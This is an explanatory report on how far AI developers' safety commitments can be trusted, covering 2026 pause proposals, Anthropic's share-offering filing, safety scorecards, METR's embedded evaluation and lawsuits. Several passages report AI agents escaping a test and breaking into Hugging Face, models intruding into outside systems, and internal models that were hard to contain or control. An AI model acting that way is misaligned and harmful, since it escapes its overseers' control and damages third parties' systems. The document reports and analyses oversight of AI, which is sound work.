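On 4 June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The article also points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in the same week as the recommendation. OpenAI endorsed the same option within days of the publication, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has also said he would support a pause.

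None of the three offered to pause first. The Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for a halt, adds that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a conditional promise has a low expected cost. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and there is a 1% chance that every serious rival agrees to verifiable terms, the expected cost of the promise is $100 million, and the goodwill it earns may be worth more.

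The conditions aren't unreasonable, though, because a pause by one company may achieve little, and competitors who agree to hold back products could violate antitrust law. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress had already drafted an antitrust bill the developers had asked for, but in mid-September the House was preparing to vote on who pays for data centres' electricity.

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies added their support within two days. Sacks answered the same evening, "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", and told the companies to stop pretending they needed anybody's permission. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium and said that making AI safe was the companies'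 responsibility.

Sacks had a point, since Anthropic and OpenAI could each have slowed down alone. Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of Amodei's plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. It left the pace of development to governments and industry, and coordination with China to the US government. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's investor documents in October and concluded that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which partly answered Sacks's point.

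### Amodei's plan for a law

With that delay came an outline of federal legislation. Amodei proposed five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and audits.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
- The government would be able to slow the most advanced development.

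The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. For the last element, Amodei said the government could either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block the training and release of new models until suitable safeguards exist. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for building safer technology, and that he suggested a federal standards centre could decide when a pause is warranted. This partly settles who would decide, which the June statements left open.

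In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) calls the plan "a federal floor, not a ceiling", so states could still set stricter rules. OpenAI and Google asked the White House for the opposite in 2025.

The plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Some critics found it too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that response, wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate the agreement.

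Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company uses regulation to serve its own interests. In October, he had complained in more detail about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft counted any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

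A rough calculation supports Sacks's objection to the threshold. A modern AI chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. But better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, so such models could fall below a high threshold. Combining a low computing threshold with a revenue threshold would address most of Sacks's objection.

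The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, and $5 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but a tenth of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales. A speed limit would instead hold back the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, while smaller ones catch up. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips for China. Many people who worry about AI risk share that view, but the controls would also handicap some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

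The more favourable reading is that a law lets a company accept limits it couldn't bear alone. In the inequality used earlier for safety requests, a rule that binds every developer reduces *L*, the revenue a company loses to rivals, because the rivals have to wait too. Anthropic's conduct fits this reading, since it is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait while asking for a legal wait at least four times as long.

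Both readings can be true of the same law. A company's motive doesn't determine whether the law is good, but it helps predict what the company will do next. If Congress exempts small firms and tightens the rules for large ones, a company that wants the limits for safety should keep supporting the bill, while one that wants a barrier against competitors should lose interest.

### What Anthropic told investors

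In the papers for its share offering, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic says that its safety commitments could hurt its business and that the business itself poses a risk to safety.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors on its first page that the company is legally a public benefit corporation, which must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Another passage covers the 30-day data retention that Fable's business customers must accept, a rule the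 company claims has been costly. Mowshowitz lends some support to this claim by listing the rule among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

Anthropic admits that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, connects this to the company's dependence on having the best models. The risk section of Anthropic's offering papers runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

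Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic's filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus covering those risks. The length is poor evidence either way, because investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its offering papers. Even a company that privately thought extinction far-fetched would therefore have a reason to mention it.

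The business plan is more informative, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In September he wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the plan that investors saw in October is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells them it will lose to its rivals otherwise. In November Amodei asked Congress to limit the same process. These positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks it must race until a law makes everyone slow down, but in that case investors have funded a strategy that the company's chief executive wants the government to restrict.

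Its contracts also make a long pause harder. Mills reports about $750 billion in computing commitments, roughly 11 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. Such a company can survive a six-week delay but might not survive a two-year delay without renegotiating.

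Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to abandon its safety commitments, so the founders would find it hard to blame them if the company dropped another one. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects directors separately. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors by itself and the other shareholders choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are expected to control must agree. The trust therefore needs the vote of a director the founders have accepted to outvote them, and Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

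The same comparison is not yet possible for OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June that the company had filed confidentially for a share offering. A confidential draft stays private until the company is nearly ready to sell shares.

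## Scorecards built from public information

Companies are hard to compare because each leaves a different record of spending, lobbying and answers to requests. Scorecard makers address this by asking the same questions about every company. They choose the items to score, decide what evidence would satisfy each one, search public documents for that evidence and combine the results. Their choices at each step can change the ranking.

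### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator is an excerpt from the commitments and is worth one point. The team counted only information that a company had published itself by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports were excluded. Two members scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

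In one excerpt, companies commit to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" to stop staff from stealing model weights. The scorers gave the point to any company that had publicly shown it ran such a programme for its models or AI services, without trying to measure whether the programme was "robust".

| Company | What the scorers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme | 1 |
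| OpenAI | No evidence | 0 |
| Salesforce | It sells insider threat detection, but nothing shows that it protects its own AI this way | 0 |
| Palantir | It does not develop frontier models, so it gets the point by default | 1 |

Anthropic earned its point for a passage in a policy and did not have to show that the programme works. OpenAI may also have had a programme. In its entry, the scorers cite a 2024 article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but their rules did not allow them to award the point on the basis of a press report.

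A yes-or-no item also doesn't show when a company weakens a commitment without dropping it entirely. In May 2025, after the study's cut-off, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, but it would still earn this point as long as it kept some kind of programme.

### What the White House scores show

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), while Amazon and Meta shared fifth place with 66.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten.

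OpenAI leads Anthropic by one item out of 30, which is too small a gap to mean much. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their judgements, roughly halfway between the 50% expected from coin tosses and perfect agreement. They disagreed on about seven items per company, which is too few to explain the 21-item gap between OpenAI and Apple.

Default points distort some of the averages. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it received all four points for watermarking, which labels content as AI-made. Many other companies benefited from the same rule, and the average for that commitment was 92%.

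Palantir's default points probably also explain why the study gives two average scores for protecting model weights. The summary gives 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the detailed results give 22.9% and the score tables show full marks for Palantir. Changing Palantir's score to zero lowers the 22.9% average to 17%.

Both figures are poor, though secrecy may partly explain them. Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero. A company that offers such a reward has good reason to advertise it, because a reward attracts no reports if nobody has heard of it.

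The scorers gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hides child exploitation. According to the Future of Life Institute, a New Mexico jury found in 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

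The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed anything, since a company might have taken the same steps without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to future pledges publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more kinds of conduct and relies more on expert judgement. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the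 six domain grades to get each company's overall score.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
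| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C may be trivial, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. One passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+. xAI's drop was larger. Its earlier grade of D starts at 1.0, so it lost at least a third of a point, and it fell from fourth place to seventh.

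The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of their safety rhetoric. They contrasted Demis Hassabis's public warnings with Google's political conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and noted that xAI was mostly silent on policy apart from Elon Musk's personal support for SB 1047.

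Anthropic is not on that list, but the institute's evidence includes a similar gap there. Amodei's warnings had become sharper, and he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, while his company weakened its commitments.

### Signatures and incidents

The index's evidence suggests that signing voluntary commitments is a poor guide to a company's practice. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, yet it had published no safety framework and finished last. Meta refused to sign the EU code and finished fourth. Detailed reporting matches the grades better. The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were the only ones of the nine to complete a long public questionnaire on their safety practices for the G7 group of large economies. The three Chinese companies are based outside the G7, so it matters less that they didn't complete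 it.

Companies also differ in what they promise to do after a serious incident. Anthropic has a written procedure for identifying incidents and reporting them within legal deadlines. Google says it aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious and unmitigated risk to public safety. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although SB 53 obliges it to report some incidents. The institute found no commitment from xAI.

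In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail.

Eight months before a 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's account. Twelve employees had reportedly seen signs of serious danger and recommended telling the police, but OpenAI did not contact them. It first said the account had not met its threshold for doing so, which was a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria.

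Anthropic's case was easier to disclose because its report also advertised the company's ability to detect attacks, while OpenAI had to answer for its own decision. A fairer comparison would need equally embarrassing incidents at both companies.

### How a company can lead while retreating

Anthropic got the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-, in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can hold because a company gets the best grade by doing better than its rivals across many indicators, even if it has weakened its own commitments. Four of the nine companies had no framework at all. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause, so Anthropic's retreat did little to worsen its position relative to them.

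A single broken promise also has little effect on a company's overall score, because safety frameworks are only one of the index's six domains. Lowering Anthropic's grade in that domain by another full letter would have reduced its overall score from 2.66 to about 2.49, still ahead of OpenAI's.

Judging a company by whether it keeps its own commitments has the opposite weakness, because a company that makes none cannot break any. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments and has no safety framework, would look better than Anthropic on that test. A customer choosing between developers will learn more from the index, while a government deciding whether to rely on a company's new voluntary pledge should look at how well the company kept its earlier ones.

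### How far to trust the scores

A third scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, ranks companies differently from the White House study, which suggests that scorecards don't measure a single quality called responsibility. The index rates 13 developers on how much they disclose about building their models, what the models can do and how people use them. IBM scored 95 out of 100, although its White House score was an ordinary 53%. OpenAI, which led the White House study, came second to last among the six companies that the index has covered every year, and Meta came last, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Both had led that group in 2023.

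The transparency index and the White House study share two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, and both reward public disclosure. Their rankings therefore probably differ mainly because their questions differ, though their evidence also dates from different years. The scorecards agree more about xAI, which scored only 14 on the transparency index and failed the safety index.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places members of the Frontier Model Forum in the middle of its ranking. It suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The average score fell 17 points in a year, to 41, but part of that drop may be due to Stanford CRFM making several indicators stricter.

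All three scorecards mark companies down for not disclosing information, much as they do for poor practice. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies favourable evidence that nobody checks, and is itself one of the indicators. xAI did not answer this time, which could explain some of its fall.

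Another concern is that the institute campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban. This indicator could affect close rankings. Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the statement, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which had no signatories. The indicator cannot explain Anthropic's lead, because no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. A panel that favoured a halt would be more likely to mark down every leading developer, particularly in existential safety, where the best grade was a D+.

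The reviewers also chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. If all seven graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade there by a full letter, OpenAI's overall score would rise by about 0.02, roughly what it needed for a C+. One reviewer could therefore change which of two neighbouring grades a company gets, but could not close the two-point gap between Anthropic and xAI.

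Once companies know a scorecard's indicators, they can work to meet them. This can be useful when the indicators measure disclosure, because publishing the information is itself the improvement. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, developers released new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. For the 2025 edition, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). But a company can also publish a good policy and ignore it. The safety index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

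Reviewers who rely on public evidence also cannot count incidents that have not happened yet or that the developer has not found, and better indicators would not change this. The reviewers placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests. Less than six weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in January and April, well before the cut-off, but the reviewers could not have counted those intrusions because Anthropic had not yet found them in its own records.

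## Evidence from outside inspectors, employees and courts

Scorecards can cover only what companies publish and what journalists uncover. Inspectors can read internal records, employees already know some of what is in them, and courts can make people answer questions under oath. Companies usually have some control over this evidence, but less than they have over their own reports.

### METR's access to Anthropic

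In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had reviewed its risk reports, had started. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, who have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them equipment, workspace and internal tools but can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

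Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publicly share information that could help malicious actors or that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The evaluators are meant to see this information and then publish their evidence and reasoning about the risks. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

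METR had already criticised Anthropic publicly in May, when it concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). One objection was that the report relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence of the overall risk. Anthropic gave METR more access later that year, so the harsh review evidently had not ended their relationship.

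Redactions had also caused few problems at first. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and examined the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR would have worded some labels differently, but judged that publishing any of the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to what the public knew about the risk.

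### A conclusion without most of its evidence

The redactions in November mattered much more. METR had spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

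METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could not overrule a redaction, but it could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

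The benchmark results that METR could publish leave much doubt about how far progress has sped up. Its main analysis found that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR settled on "about twice" partly because of evidence it can't show. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

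Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument.

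A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the missing material in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same reason as McCandlish and called the loss of verifiability "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

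Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the stated grounds, because rivals learn nothing from a document that stays confidential. Anthropic might still fear a leak, or similar demands from a dozen other legislatures. It could offer to let committee members read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy, which would reduce the risk of a leak but not the risk of similar demands.

Even with these limits, the public learned of an omission from Anthropic's public August risk report because METR read both the public and private versions. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that it seemed plausible that the company did exceed that factor overall.

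METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. The check could have produced the kind of independent figure that was missing from the argument over OpenAI's 20% pledge. The cancellation doesn't show that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic.

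### Who controls an inspection

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Four facts help test the comparison: who picks the questions, who pays, who may publish and who can end the inspection.

| | METR at Anthropic | Government supervisors at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions | METR controls its methods, but Anthropic can decline requests | The supervisors, who have a legal right to the bank's records |
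| Who pays | METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models | Often the bank, through compulsory fees |
| Who may publish | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | The supervisors, though they keep most findings confidential |
| Who can end it | Anthropic | The government, not the bank |

Bank supervisors are less financially independent than METR and publish less of what they find, but a bank has more reason to fear them. It can't send them away or stop paying them, and they can order it to change. METR has no such powers. Its influence depends almost entirely on what it can publish, so a redaction weakens it more than confidentiality weakens a bank supervisor.

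SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. During the November study, it also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

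The point about authority is correct, and METR has previously denied being an auditor. Money is less of a problem, since METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Social ties are harder to remove because few people understand these models well, and many of them have worked with or befriended someone at a developer. METR also acknowledges a more direct pressure, which is that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

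Six weeks before the November study came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, proposed a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. The November study falls well short of that standard, mainly because of what Anthropic withheld.

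Other developers have given METR access on narrower terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact or anonymise non-public information, and any of them could withdraw partway through for any reason. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR explicitly flagged redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, so an unflagged passage may also be incomplete.

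OpenAI has since given METR access for specific investigations, including the six-day study of the Hugging Face incident. METR's reviews have found weaknesses in internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR lists no review devoted to Google, Meta or xAI alone, which spares those companies some criticism. Evaluators can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their work, as UK AISI found in September.

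### What employees say, and who stays quiet

Employees can see how a company works without an invitation. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

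Signing the letter took some courage, but less than one might infer from the number of signatories, because employees could sign without contradicting their employers. The signatories addressed the government, and in June Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern about the pace of AI was common among staff, but much weaker evidence that they thought their own companies were breaking promises.

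Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far ahead of the public ones, and internal tests had shown that they were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

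OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back, as it did six days later. Neither reply is a denial. But Axios relied on unnamed sources, and "many" is hard to interpret. In a company of 5,000 people, 100 worried employees would seem like a lot to a reporter but be only 2% of the staff.

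People who resign usually put their names to their reasons. Three did so early in 2026:

- Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. It spoke of constant pressure to set aside what matters most but accused the company of no specific breach.
- Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, left the same week over advertising in ChatGPT, arguing in The New York Times that it could exploit what users had confided to the chatbot.
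- Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. Kalinowski objected that the company had announced the deal before defining safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Outsiders could examine the decisions that Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to, because OpenAI had made both public. Sharma's letter is more about how it felt to work at Anthropic than about anything an outsider could verify.

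Resignations also overstate discontent, while surveys of the remaining staff understate it. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 300 (30%) doubt its safety practices. If 25% of the doubters and 5% of the others leave within a year, doubters make up 68% of those who leave but only 25% of those who stay.

Many employees also have a financial reason to stay silent, because they hold shares in the company and could lose a good deal of money if their public criticism delayed a product. A warning from someone who still owns shares is therefore more credible, and their silence is less informative. Cotra makes the related point that outside scientists stand to gain far less from faster AI development than employees do.

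In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped these contract terms and released former employees from them. The terms may have discouraged complaints, so the small number from former employees before then is weaker evidence that OpenAI's record was good.

Besides banning retaliation, California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report. But the ban protects only staff who handle these risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An engineer with other duties who notices a danger, or a safety researcher who goes to the press, would have to rely on other laws.

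### How a safety claim becomes a deception claim

American law forbids companies from deceiving customers, but it has no general rule against being careless while claiming to be careful. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or do. Many states have similar laws, and an attorney general often doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

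Whether a safety claim meets that test depends a great deal on its wording, as three hypothetical statements show.

| Statement | When it could be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Rarely, because it is too vague for anyone to prove false |
| "We test every model before release" | If the company released one without testing it |
| "We will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" | If the company had no intention of pausing when it said so |

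The FTC has already used this approach against a seller of AI products. In 2024 it alleged that Evolv Technology had made false claims about how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons in schools and other places. Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, so the orders are not evidence of wrongdoing. But a company that had advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers would have to show the FTC what it had done to check that claim.

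Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and California followed in November. No court has yet tested their allegations. To win its deception claim, California has to connect the escape of OpenAI's agents to something the company told the public. Proving the escape isn't enough, because a company can describe its precautions honestly and still have an accident. OpenAI's account of the warnings it received in May and June could help the state make that connection, if the company was making reassuring statements about its security at the same time.

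OpenAI replied that California is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. This helps its defense if OpenAI had itself warned the public that agents might escape, because a reasonable customer was then less likely to be misled. The complaint about unfair treatment is weaker, since a company can't usually defend a misleading statement by pointing out that its competitors have the same fault.

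### What witnesses said in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case was about OpenAI's structure and money, but it also produced sworn evidence about safety.

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the company's deployment safety board. She said this was untrue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that in 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati.

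Sutskever's and Murati's testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath. But their accounts are less independent than they appear, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. Both had also left to run competing companies. Altman defended his honesty on the stand, and OpenAI portrayed the suit as a competitor's attempt to slow the company down.

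In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. OpenAI therefore won on timing, and the verdict does not settle whether Murati's account of the safety board is accurate.

### Telling the truth or promising less

A company that fears being sued for deception can protect itself by checking that its statements are true or by making fewer of them. Anthropic has arguably done both, since its November filing to investors was candid and its SB 53 framework contains little detail.

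Legal exposure is therefore likely to improve companies' statements about the present more than their promises about the future. A company can check today whether it tested a model, but it can't be sure that it will still want to pause in two years, when a rival may be ahead. Its lawyers will object much more to a promise to pause than to a statement about testing.

A company can't comply with a mandatory disclosure rule by staying silent. But the summary of outside evaluators' work that SB 53 requires doesn't have to include the evidence they relied on, so Anthropic could withhold most of METR's best evidence.
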